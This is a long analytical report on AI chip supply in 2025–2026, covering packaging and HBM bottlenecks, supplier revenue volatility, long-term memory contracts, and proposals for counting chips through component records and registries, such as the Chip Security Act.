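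These numbers are less certain than Nvidia's. Epoch AI infers TPU volumes from estimates of Broadcom's costs and profit margin, and its estimate for the first quarter ranges from 261,000 to 628,000. The third-quarter figure also leaves out any TPUs supplied by Google's newer partner, MediaTek. Broadcom's forecasts confirm rapid growth, however. The company expected $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue, including networking chips, in its fiscal second quarter of 2026 and $21.7 billion in its fourth, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

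### Who gets the scarce capacity

Suppliers promise much of their capacity a year or more ahead, so a company that orders late may find little left at any price. IFP reported in March 2026 that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for the year, more than half of TSMC's expected output. *Masters of the Supply Chain* (Bajarin, 2026) put the figure at about 650,000, or roughly half.

If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 during 2026, it could package about 1.2 million wafers over the year. The two estimates would then give Nvidia between 54 and 71 percent, leaving 350,000 to 550,000 wafers for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 59 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025, so its share would fall slightly under the lower estimate and rise under the higher one, leaving competitors a smaller share than they had in 2025.

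Bajarin's supply-chain contacts said Nvidia was also securing most of the capacity TSMC added to its plans. He expected packaging supply to fall 25 to 30 percent short through 2027, a larger gap than TrendForce's sources expected in June. He warned that smaller chip designers could not count on the delivery dates they had announced.

Money helps a buyer most when it is paid early and under a binding commitment. A memory maker that builds a factory risks having no customers for it when it opens, and a purchase commitment moves part of that risk to the buyer. Nvidia's memory commitments reached $160 billion in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. By November, its total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, and Kerravala reported that some supply agreements ran to the end of the decade.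 Nvidia has also signed agreements with two substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to support extra capacity.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that suppliers could "take it to the bank" when Nvidia made them a promise (PYMNTS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*). IFP reported that some TSMC customers had offered double the normal price for advanced wafers. A start-up may be willing to pay more per wafer, but it can't offer the same assurance as Nvidia that it will still be buying in three years.

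Google has tried to avoid depending on one route to TSMC. Tom's Hardware reported that MediaTek initially booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers for its TPU work and that the number could rise to 150,000 by 2027. AI developers also reserve finished computing power far in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*.

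Nvidia also has to choose which of its own products to prioritize. In March 2026 it reportedly moved TSMC capacity from H200s for China to Rubin. Other reports said it would cut production of some gaming GPUs by as much as 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips.

### Why growth slowed after 2023

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The time it took for quarterly sales of computing power to double therefore rose from less than five months to about nine.

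Judging by Nvidia's sales, the explanation seems more complicated than component shortages alone. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and counts each B200 as about 2.3 H100s, a ratio derived from IFP's figures.

| Quarter | Nvidia AI chips sold | H100-equivalents | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | 0.44 |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | 0.96 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,208,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.98 |

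The number of chips grew 2.7-fold in 2023 and 2.6-fold in 2024. In 2023 the average chip also became more than twice as powerful, because the H100 replaced the older A100. Average power did not jump like that again in 2024. Blackwell made up only a sixth of the chips sold in the last quarter of that year, partly because of its redesign. More than one in four were H20s, which Nvidia had made much slower to comply with US limits on exports to China.

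Packaging may well have limited the number of chips in both 2023 and 2024. But the limit was about equally loose in each year, so it can't explain much of the drop in Nvidia's growth. The gap between chip generations explains most of the drop.

By the last quarter of 2025, sales of H100s and H200s had fallen to 23,000, and most of Nvidia's sales were Blackwell chips. If the computing power it sold grew about 2.5-fold that year, in line with the market, it sold roughly the same number of chips in late 2025 as a year earlier, despite a backlog of millions. A Blackwell chip needs more memory and a larger interposer than an H100, so the extra components went into bigger chips rather than more of them. Component shortages are therefore a better explanation for growth staying near 2.5-fold in 2025 than for its fall in 2024.

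Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown in 2026, but they were not statistically significant. They may reflect another gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Rubin's $20 billion debut and the jump in TPU shipments both came later, so growth could speed up again.

### Power, buildings and money

VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call lists power, financing, memory and chip factories as constraints on AI computing, without ranking them. These constraints affect the figures in different ways.

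Epoch AI counts chips when designers sell them, so its growth rate doesn't change if a chip then sits in storage for six months because its data centre has no electricity. Power and construction delays can hold up a cluster without slowing chip sales, unless customers expect the delay and postpone their orders. Some customers may have done so, but Nvidia's backlog suggests that others were ready to buy in their place.

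Power needs are growing fast. A Blackwell Ultra GPU can draw twice as much power as an H100, so a company that buys the same number of GPUs as before can need twice as much electricity for its new chips. By July 2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the demand of New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The largest companies have nevertheless built quickly. The record for computing power in a single data centre rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. Chip sales have doubled more slowly, every nine months. But the record covers only the largest data centre at any time, and companies without their own power plants or early grid connections may have waited much longer.

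Rental prices show that computing power was scarce, but not which shortage was responsible. According to IFP, the median on-demand price of an H200 in the cloud rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, even though prices usually fall as chips age. Weak demand would have lowered the price, while a shortage of either new chips or powered buildings would have raised it.

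Limits on financing had not clearly slowed chip sales by late 2026, but they were tightening. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Any spending above cash flow has to come from borrowing, new shares or savings. Outside investors were already helping to pay for AI developers' computing power. Broadcom arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion was for a one-gigawatt project.

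Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year and that faster growth in computing power would require dramatic economic changes. Even if memory and packaging became plentiful, repeating the sixfold growth of 2023 would cost far more than it did that year, when the market was much smaller.

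## Did suppliers' revenue become more or less volatile when shortages eased?

Suppliers' revenue did not become consistently more or less volatile when shortages eased. After the component shortage of 2021–22, quarterly sales growth became more erratic at Cisco, Micron and SK Hynix but steadier at Arista. When the packaging shortage eased in 2025, there was no clear effect on the volatility of Nvidia's or TSMC's sales. Micron's revenue has swung more during the current memory shortage than it did in the slump of 2022–23, because memory prices have risen so fast.

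### Price swings and volume swings

Revenue is price multiplied by the number of units sold, so quarterly growth has two parts:

revenue growth = (1 + price growth) × (1 + volume growth) − 1

While orders exceed capacity, a supplier sells everything it can make, so its sales volume grows only as fast as its capacity, and most changes in revenue come from price. Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67 percent between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. Prices rose by a little over 60 percent and volume by only a few percent, according to the call transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reported that DRAM revenue rose another 27 percent in the following quarter, again mostly because of higher prices.

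Once capacity catches up with demand, buyers stop bidding against one another, so prices can stabilise. But suppliers then sell only what customers want that quarter, which depends on when customers open their data centres, finish their tests or decide they have enough stock.

Buyers also cancel some orders. Suppose a buyer needs 100 switches and orders 100 from each of two suppliers, planning to keep whichever arrive first. Each supplier delivers 40 in the first quarter. The buyer now needs only 20 more, so it takes 10 from each and cancels the remaining 100. Each supplier's sales fall from 40 to 10, although it had orders for 60 more.

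Sales can also drop without any cancellations. A customer facing a year's wait orders a year ahead. When the wait shortens to three months, the customer can stop ordering until it has used what it already has.

Easing shortages can therefore make prices steadier but volumes more volatile. If supply keeps growing into a surplus, prices also fall, and the swings in price and volume together make revenue more volatile.

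### Measuring volatility in HBM sales

One way to measure revenue volatility is the standard deviation of quarterly growth, which shows how far growth typically strays from its own average:

volatility = √[sum of (growth − average growth)² ÷ (number of growth rates − 1)]

Volatility is measured in percentage points. A supplier whose revenue grows by exactly 20 percent every quarter has a volatility of zero, as does one whose revenue stays flat.

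Epoch AI's estimates of worldwide HBM sales in 2024 and 2025 give seven growth rates, which average 25.6 percent.

| Quarter | HBM sales | Growth | Difference from average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.5 billion | | |
| Q2 2024 | $3.5 billion | 40% | +14 |
| Q3 2024 | $4.9 billion | 40% | +14 |
| Q4 2024 | $7.5 billion | 53% | +27 |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5 billion | −13% | −39 |
| Q2 2025 | $7.9 billion | 22% | −4 |
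| Q3 2025 | $9.5 billion | 20% | −5 |
| Q4 2025 | $11.2 billion | 18% | −8 |

The squared differences add up to about 2,790. Dividing by six gives 465, and the square root of that is 22 points. More than half of the total comes from the first quarter of 2025. Without that quarter's growth rate, volatility would be 14 points.

The volatility of HBM sales, measured separately for each year, was about 8 points in 2024 and 17 in 2025. Packaging shortages eased in 2025, but HBM became scarcer, and sales fell in the middle of the HBM shortage. The higher volatility therefore isn't evidence that easing made HBM sales less steady.

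Export rules are a better explanation, since Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the US controls of December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung sent $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of HBM to China that month. If fourth-quarter sales had been $1.5 billion lower, sales in the next quarter would have risen by 8 percent.

Nvidia was also moving to Blackwell at the time, and Epoch AI lists new products and early customer orders among the reasons for uneven HBM sales.

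The quarterly figures are also uncertain, and Epoch AI is more confident in the annual totals. If $0.5 billion of the sales in late 2024 belonged in early 2025, the fall would disappear and volatility would be 16 points instead of 22. But separate reports that HBM shipments shrank in early 2025 suggest that the fall was real.

### Six suppliers before and after

The table shows the same measure for six suppliers. The TSMC figures cover only revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, using data collected by Epoch AI. The other figures cover total revenue, taken from the companies' quarterly results.

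| Supplier | While supply was tight | Volatility, in points | After it eased | Volatility, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Quarters ending October 2021 to January 2023 | 2.2 | April 2023 to July 2024 | 7.8 |
| Arista | Q3 2021 to Q4 2022 | 5.2 | Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | 2.7 |
| Micron | Quarters ending March 2021 to June 2022 | 9.1 | September 2022 to November 2023 | 20.7 |
| SK Hynix | Q1 2021 to Q2 2022 | 8.3 | Q3 2022 to Q4 2023 | 33.3 |
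| Nvidia | Quarters ending April 2024 to April 2025 | 2.7 | July 2025 to January 2026 | 8.5 |
| TSMC | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | 18.7 | Q2 to Q4 2025 | 9.1 |

#### Cisco and Arista

Cisco, a much larger maker of networking equipment than Arista, is an example of how sales volume can start to depend on when customers buy. In the quarter ending October 2021, its product orders were 33 percent higher than a year earlier, but revenue was only 8 percent higher because it could not get enough parts. In the quarter ending April 2023, orders were 23 percent lower than a year earlier, but revenue was 14 percent higher because Cisco was delivering what customers had ordered during the shortage.

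When those old orders ran out, Cisco's quarterly revenue fell from $15.2 billion in July 2023 to $12.8 billion in January 2024. In November 2023 the company told investors customers still had one to two quarters' worth of delivered equipment to install. It had earlier said cancellations were below their pre-pandemic rate, so early ordering was probably a bigger cause of the drop than duplicate orders.

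Cisco also bought the software company Splunk in March 2024, which added to its revenue in the last two quarters of the comparison. Excluding Splunk's sales lowers Cisco's post-shortage volatility only slightly, to about 7 points.

Arista went through the same shortage, but its revenue grew every quarter, by 6 to 20 percent while parts were scarce and by 2 to 8 percent afterwards. Much of its business came from a few very large cloud companies that kept expanding. Volatility and average growth both halved, so the swings hardly changed relative to average growth. Arista's lower volatility may therefore reflect slower growth more than better supply.

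#### Micron and SK Hynix

There was a glut of memory after mid-2022. As people bought fewer devices, phone and PC makers used the memory they had stockpiled during the pandemic instead of ordering more. Micron's quarterly revenue fell from $8.6 billion to $3.7 billion in nine months. In the worst quarter, which ended in early December 2022, it sold about 25% less DRAM than in the previous quarter, at prices more than 20% lower.

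Revenue has not been steady during the current shortage either. Micron's revenue rose from $9.3 billion in the quarter ending May 2025 to $41.5 billion a year later, according to Micron (2026), and to $54.2 billion in the quarter after that. The volatility of its revenue was about 27 points over the six quarters to summer 2026, compared with 21 in the glut.

SK Hynix had the opposite experience. Ganglani reported that the company's revenue reached a record 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, up 32 percent from the previous quarter. Assuming equal growth in each of the first two quarters of 2026, revenue volatility over the six quarters ending in the third quarter was about 18 points, roughly half its level in the glut.

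SK Hynix sells more HBM than Micron, which may explain some of the difference between the two companies. In December 2025, Micron said it had already agreed on prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM, so HBM prices could not jump from quarter to quarter as ordinary DRAM prices did. SK Hynix's revenue swings were also exceptionally large during the glut, so much of the drop in its volatility comes from that high starting point.

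A weakness of this measure is that it treats rises and falls in revenue alike. Micron's revenue growth of about 75 percent in one quarter raised its volatility more than its 39 percent fall in late 2022 did, but only the fall would have made it hard for the company to pay for a new factory.

#### Nvidia and TSMC

Nvidia's revenue volatility tripled after the packaging shortage eased in 2025, but an export rule accounts for almost all of the increase. After the April 2025 limits on exports to China, Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the quarter ending in July. Total revenue grew only 6 percent that quarter and 22 percent the next. Adding $4 billion back to each of the three quarters after the shortage eased lowers volatility to 2.5 points, about the same as before it eased.

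Nvidia has since grown steadily, even though packaging supply is tight again. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 2026, up 20 percent from the previous quarter.

TSMC's volatility halved, but much of the drop is seasonal. Phone makers buy most of their chips in the second half of the year, so TSMC's sales often dip in the first quarter. The period of tight packaging included a first quarter and the period of easing did not. Comparing only the second to fourth quarters of each year gives a volatility of 11 points in 2024 and 9 in 2025. TSMC does not publish its packaging revenue, and AI chips used only about a tenth of these wafers, so even a larger change would be weak evidence about packaging.

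The MI325X, an AI chip from Nvidia's main GPU rival, AMD, sold less well than expected despite the industry-wide shortage. AMD's AI chip revenue fell between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Its stock of finished products doubled during 2025, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, though that includes ordinary server processors.

### How much can six cases prove?

Six growth rates give only a rough estimate of volatility. By a standard statistical test, two volatility figures based on six quarters each must differ by a factor of about 2.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The differences for Cisco and SK Hynix are that large, but those for Micron and Arista are not. The test also assumes each quarter's growth is independent of the last, which is rarely true of a company working through old orders.

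Cisco's result also depends partly on the choice of dates. The shortage has no exact end date, because supply improved gradually and companies don't announce the day a shortage ends. If the dividing line is moved one quarter later, Cisco's volatility is 3.1 points before it and 7.1 after, and the difference no longer passes the test. Its revenue still became more volatile, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table.

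Memory and networking suppliers came out of the 2021–22 shortage as many customers were cutting back, but in 2025 AI companies were ready to buy almost any chip that extra packaging capacity made possible. Nvidia already had a backlog of orders, so a modest easing of the packaging shortage would not have left it short of buyers. The 2025 cases therefore can't show what would happen if supply fully caught up with demand.

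New products and export rules also changed sales in 2025, and correcting for the H20 alone reversed Nvidia's result. Differences in the length of quarters can also distort growth rates. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending January 2027, 12 percent more than in the previous quarter. But secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4 percent.

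The best-supported conclusion is that suppliers' revenue became more volatile when easing turned into a surplus or left customers with equipment they had not yet installed. There is little evidence about partial easing, when orders still exceed supply.

### Revenue that arrives a year after the switch

A supplier does not always record revenue when it delivers equipment. If the customer has the right to test new equipment before accepting it, the supplier usually can't record the revenue until the customer accepts. Until then, it records what it has billed as deferred revenue, a liability on its balance sheet. Deferred revenue also includes advance payments for support contracts.

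Arista's customers can take 12 to 18 months to accept new AI networks, which makes its revenue "lumpy", according to Futurum Research's *Arista Networks Q4 FY 2025* (2026). Suppose a supplier delivers $100 million of equipment every quarter, of which $60 million is familiar and counts as revenue at once. The other $40 million is new. If customers accept the first three quarters' new equipment together in the seventh quarter, revenue looks like this:

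| Quarter | Deliveries | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, each | $100 million | $60 million |
| 7 | $100 million | $180 million |

In this example, customers take 12, 15 and 18 months to accept their equipment, all within Arista's usual range. Revenue triples in the seventh quarter even though deliveries stay constant.

Acceptance delays make it harder to see how easing shortages affected revenue. Arista reported better supply in August 2026, but some of the equipment it could then ship may not count as revenue until late 2027. A jump in revenue in 2026 may come from equipment that Arista delivered in 2025, when it was still waiting up to a year for some parts.

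In the third quarter of 2026, Arista's deferred revenue fell from $6.9 billion to $6.8 billion, according to AlphaSense, so Arista recognised slightly more revenue than it billed. This small net decline can't explain all of that quarter's revenue, though large releases from the balance and large additions to it could have offset each other.

### Long-term contracts move the risk to buyers

Micron has used long-term contracts to pass part of the risk of building new factories to its customers. It had signed 16 of these contracts by June 2026 and 26 by October. Seven of the first 16 are with large and medium-sized customers and typically run for five years, to the end of 2030. The other nine are with smaller automotive companies and generally run for three years.

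The contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer must pay for an agreed volume even if it no longer wants it. The largest contracts also set a minimum price, and a maximum close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The maximum protects the customer if prices rise, but if prices collapse, the customer has to keep paying the minimum while competitors without contracts buy for less.

Customers backed the first 16 agreements with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, according to S&P Global. By October the total had reached $32 billion. Micron will return the cash over the later years of the contracts, but Fortune (2026) reported that customers who abandon their contracts will not get it back.

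This example uses invented numbers to show how much such contracts could steady revenue. In a slump, the market price halves and customers without contracts buy a quarter less. Customers with contracts still buy their full volume, at a minimum price 30 percent below the starting price.

| Share of volume under contract | Fall in revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 35% | 51% |
| 50% | 46% |

Micron expected its 26 agreements to cover more than 35 percent of revenue through 2030, and aimed to cover about half eventually. Contracts covering that much revenue would reduce a slump like the one in the example but not prevent it.

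Fourteen of the first 16 agreements guaranteed Micron at least $100 billion in total. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, that is about $5.6 billion a quarter, only a tenth of Micron's revenue in the summer of 2026 but more than its revenue in any quarter of fiscal 2023. The contracts also limit how much Micron can gain from further price rises, so they should reduce revenue swings in both directions.

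Equipment makers and chip designers now carry more of the risk. Arista's purchase commitments of $11.4 billion equal about 20 months of the cost of sales implied by its 2027 forecast. Yet it said it could see only about two quarters ahead, and customers had not placed all their orders for 2027. If they bought less than expected, Arista would still have to pay for the parts.

Nvidia's exposure is far larger. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter ending October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia would use them up in a little over six quarters if its cost of sales kept growing by 20 percent a quarter, but would take more than three years if that growth stopped.

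## Can component records show how much computing power exists?

Component records can show the maximum number of AI chips that could exist in the world, but not where the chips are, who uses them or how much useful work they do. Memory makers, packaging firms and chip designers already record the parts they sell one another. A government with access to those records could add up the parts and calculate the maximum number of chips that could be made from them, a method called component accounting in this report.

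### From memory stacks to a maximum number of chips

HBM is a convenient part to count, because three companies make nearly all of it and most of it goes into AI chips. The calculation is:

maximum chips = (stacks shipped + stacks taken from storage) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

Suppose the memory makers ship 8 million 12-layer HBM3E stacks in a quarter, all for Blackwell Ultra chips, which need eight each. That is enough for 1 million chips, or 950,000 if 5 percent of packages fail.

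A government would not know any of these inputs exactly. In the table, shipment reports may be wrong by 5 percent, and buyers may have added or removed up to 800,000 stored stacks.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks shipped | 7.6 million | 8.0 million | 8.4 million |
| Stacks taken from storage | −0.8 million | 0 | 0.8 million |
| Packaging yield | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Chips | 765,000 | 950,000 | 1,127,000 |

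The high figure, 19 percent above the middle one, is a cautious upper limit. It is unlikely that all three inputs are at their extremes, so a simulation like Epoch AI's would give a narrower range.

The choice of chip can matter more than these errors. If a designer put six stacks on each chip instead of eight, the same memory would be enough for a third more chips. The 950,000 Blackwell Ultra chips equal about 2.4 million H100s in 8-bit computing power. If the same stacks went into a new chip with the H100's ratio of memory to computing power, the total would be 3.4 million H100-equivalents.

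Packaging and logic records would narrow an estimate based on memory, because whichever of the three is scarcest limits the number of finished chips. If there is enough memory for 950,000 chips but packaging firms report only 700,000, the remaining memory is either in storage or with a firm that doesn't report. Gaming GPUs and other chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) need a separate count.

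Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips equivalent to Blackwell Ultra the industry could produce. They chose HBM because it was the bottleneck. A part in surplus would have given a limit far above the number of chips made.

### The memory that went to China in 2024

In the last quarter of 2024, the estimated needs of the four largest US chip designers did not account for 36 percent of the world's HBM supply, about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. Epoch AI links much of this gap to stockpiling by Chinese companies before the US export controls of December 2024.

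SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. Epoch AI assumes most were 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, because Huawei's Ascend 910B chip has 64 gigabytes in four stacks. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, 7 million 16-gigabyte stacks would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or half to nearly two-thirds of the unmatched supply. The same number of 24-gigabyte stacks would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion at those prices. The rest of the unmatched supply may be other companies' purchases, stored memory or errors in the estimate. On another page, Epoch AI gives the unmatched share as about 38 percent.

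A regulator would have had little warning from the percentage alone, because it had been at least 32 percent in every quarter of 2024. In dollars, the gap grew from roughly $1.7 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth. It then fell to $940 million once the controls were in force, which is the clearer sign of a stockpile. But Epoch AI already knew about the reported stockpiling when it interpreted the gap, so this was not a blind test.

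Seven million stacks would be enough for at most 1.75 million Ascend 910Bs, or about 1.6 million if a tenth of the packages failed. Huawei would also need enough working logic dies, so its output could be much lower.

### Chips that Nvidia could not sell

Component accounting can include chips that never appear in sales figures. Nvidia took $1.9 billion off the book value of the H20 chips that the April 2025 export rules stopped it from selling. Epoch AI divided that amount by the estimated cost of making one H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in separate reports.

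Those numbers imply that each H20 cost about $2,700 to $3,200 to make. The match supports Epoch AI's estimates of what goes into a chip and what the parts cost. But it tests the conversion from dollars to chips rather than from HBM shipments to chips, and an overestimate for one part could cancel out an underestimate for another. The separate reports may also have drawn on Nvidia's disclosures, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

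The H20s also affect the estimate of China's stockpile. Epoch AI assumes some of their memory went into packages in late 2024. If Nvidia made more of the H20s in 2025 than Epoch AI assumes, even more of the HBM from late 2024 would be unaccounted for.

Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. A regulator who counted only sales would have left them out, although Nvidia could still sell them.

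### Where the chips go and who uses them

Component records end when a chip is finished, so researchers use trade data to follow chips between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China.

Smuggling moves chips without changing how many memory stacks or packages the suppliers sold. Trade data suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. After a denial in 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged under oath that there were reports of smuggling (Linford, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record*).

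Even a list of owners would not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used between 1.3 million and 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind between 1.0 million and 2.5 million. DeepMind's range is wide because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other work.

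Epoch AI's middle estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million, so well over half of the computing power was probably in use elsewhere or not in use.

A count of chips also does not show how much computing power goes to training and how much to inference. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, but put a larger share into research in 2024. The same chips can be used for training or inference, so a developer can shift from serving customers to training a new model without buying hardware.

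### More work from the same hardware

H100-equivalents usually measure only arithmetic speed, but newer chips have also become faster at reading from memory and exchanging data with one another.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this raw speed with the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that work through long tasks on their own. Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The agent figure comes from an index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

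Nvidia claims much larger gains for its newest chips. In *More Performance From Every Byte*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Elmeleegy (2026) says that memory per GPU rose only about 3 percent from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin, while agent output per dollar rose up to 30-fold on one benchmark. The 30-fold figure is the seller's best case and depends on prices as well as speed, so a regulator couldn't use it to estimate how many agents a given number of chips could run.

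The choice of model matters even more. Li and Bye estimated that the hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could run enough copies of the most capable models to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion, which is 11 to 57 times as many. The comparison does not account for how well each model does the work.

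A government concerned about the number of agents would therefore need information about models and software as well as chips. Raw computing power is still relevant to limits on training, because existing rules are based on the number of operations needed to train a model.

### What suppliers and owners would report

Epoch AI has to infer most of its numbers from revenue and analysts' estimates, but a government could require companies to report the numbers directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers, factories and their suppliers report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. The body would first define which chips count as high-performance, then check the reports with regular and surprise audits.

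*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests choosing the companies by identifying current bottlenecks in chip production. In late 2026, the list would include the three HBM makers and TSMC. It would have to change as production moved, for example if Intel or outside packaging firms took over more of TSMC's work.

To follow chips from production to retirement, a government would need several kinds of report:

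| Who would report | What they would report | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers | HBM shipments, by type and buyer | The most chips the memory allows |
| Packaging firms | Packages started and failed, by design | How many working chips they made |
| Chip designers | Serial numbers, stocks and first buyers | Where each chip went first |
| Chip owners | Resales, failures and retirements | Who owns each chip now |

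The last two rows describe a chip registry. According to a 2023 article in Asterisk magazine, manufacturers already put unique numbers on advanced chips, and the numbers are fairly hard to remove. A registry would store each number with the owner's name, and the owner would have to update the record whenever the chip changed hands. A government agency, an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could run the registry.

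Component records would help check whether the registry was complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry to nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors check whether the amount of material entering a plant equals the total that leaves, remains or is lost.

Suppose a registry lists 900,000 Blackwell Ultra chips for the quarter in the first example. The estimate from memory shipments was 950,000, with a range of 765,000 to 1,127,000, so the difference would not prove that any chips were missing from the registry. Yet 50,000 of these chips would be enough for a large cluster, equal to about 125,000 H100s. If suppliers also reported failed packages and stored memory, and this cut the error to 1 percent, a gap of that size would be worth investigating.

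The same paper rates registries as feasible in the near term and says governments can already analyse trade data. Older chips would be harder to cover. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. It argues for registering even fairly modest data-centre chips, because registration is cheap and makes it easier to add oversight later.

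Rapid growth makes the older chips less important. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. A registry that had recorded only new chips since that January would have covered about two-thirds of the total by December.

### Protecting commercial secrets

Suppliers have good reason to object to such reports. A competitor could use Nvidia's packaging orders to work out when a new chip was coming and how many Nvidia planned to sell. Yields would reveal a manufacturer's costs, and memory buyers could use SK Hynix's shipment figures to bargain over prices. Sastry and colleagues include leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of compute governance. A list of chip locations could also help a foreign government plan sabotage.

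Proposed safeguards include leaving out small-scale computing, using methods that protect privacy and setting legal limits on what officials can do. A registry also requires less sensitive information than a check on how developers use their chips. It records who owns each chip but not the details of training runs, which developers guard most closely.

Regulators could also wait for some of the data, because component accounting needs records of past shipments, not future orders. Epoch AI assumes that packaging begins about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so a report filed eight weeks after the memory is used would still arrive around the time of the sale. The regulator could then publish only world totals. Delayed reports of who bought each chip would be less useful for stopping smugglers, who can move a chip soon after its sale.

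An international registry would be harder to agree on, because governments competing in AI would have to share information with each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also warns that a government could press companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively rule out secret government data centres. Records from several countries would make false reports harder to hide. If a chip designer left chips out of its report, its total might no longer match the records of memory makers in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan.

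### Proposals and laws in late 2026

By early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have passed a law creating a general chip registry or requiring reports of HBM and packaging volumes. Existing export controls apply to particular sales and training thresholds to particular models, so neither covers the total number of chips.

The closest US proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop exported chips from being smuggled to China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November, lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Linford reported on December 3 that lawmakers were still pushing to include chip curbs.

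The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose how to check for diverted chips. The options include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site and signals from the chip that help verify its location. *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses this kind of location check. The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement.

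The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They had not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections.

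The committee's version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It would not require a count of chips in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power.

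## Did cutting off memory exports limit China's AI chips?

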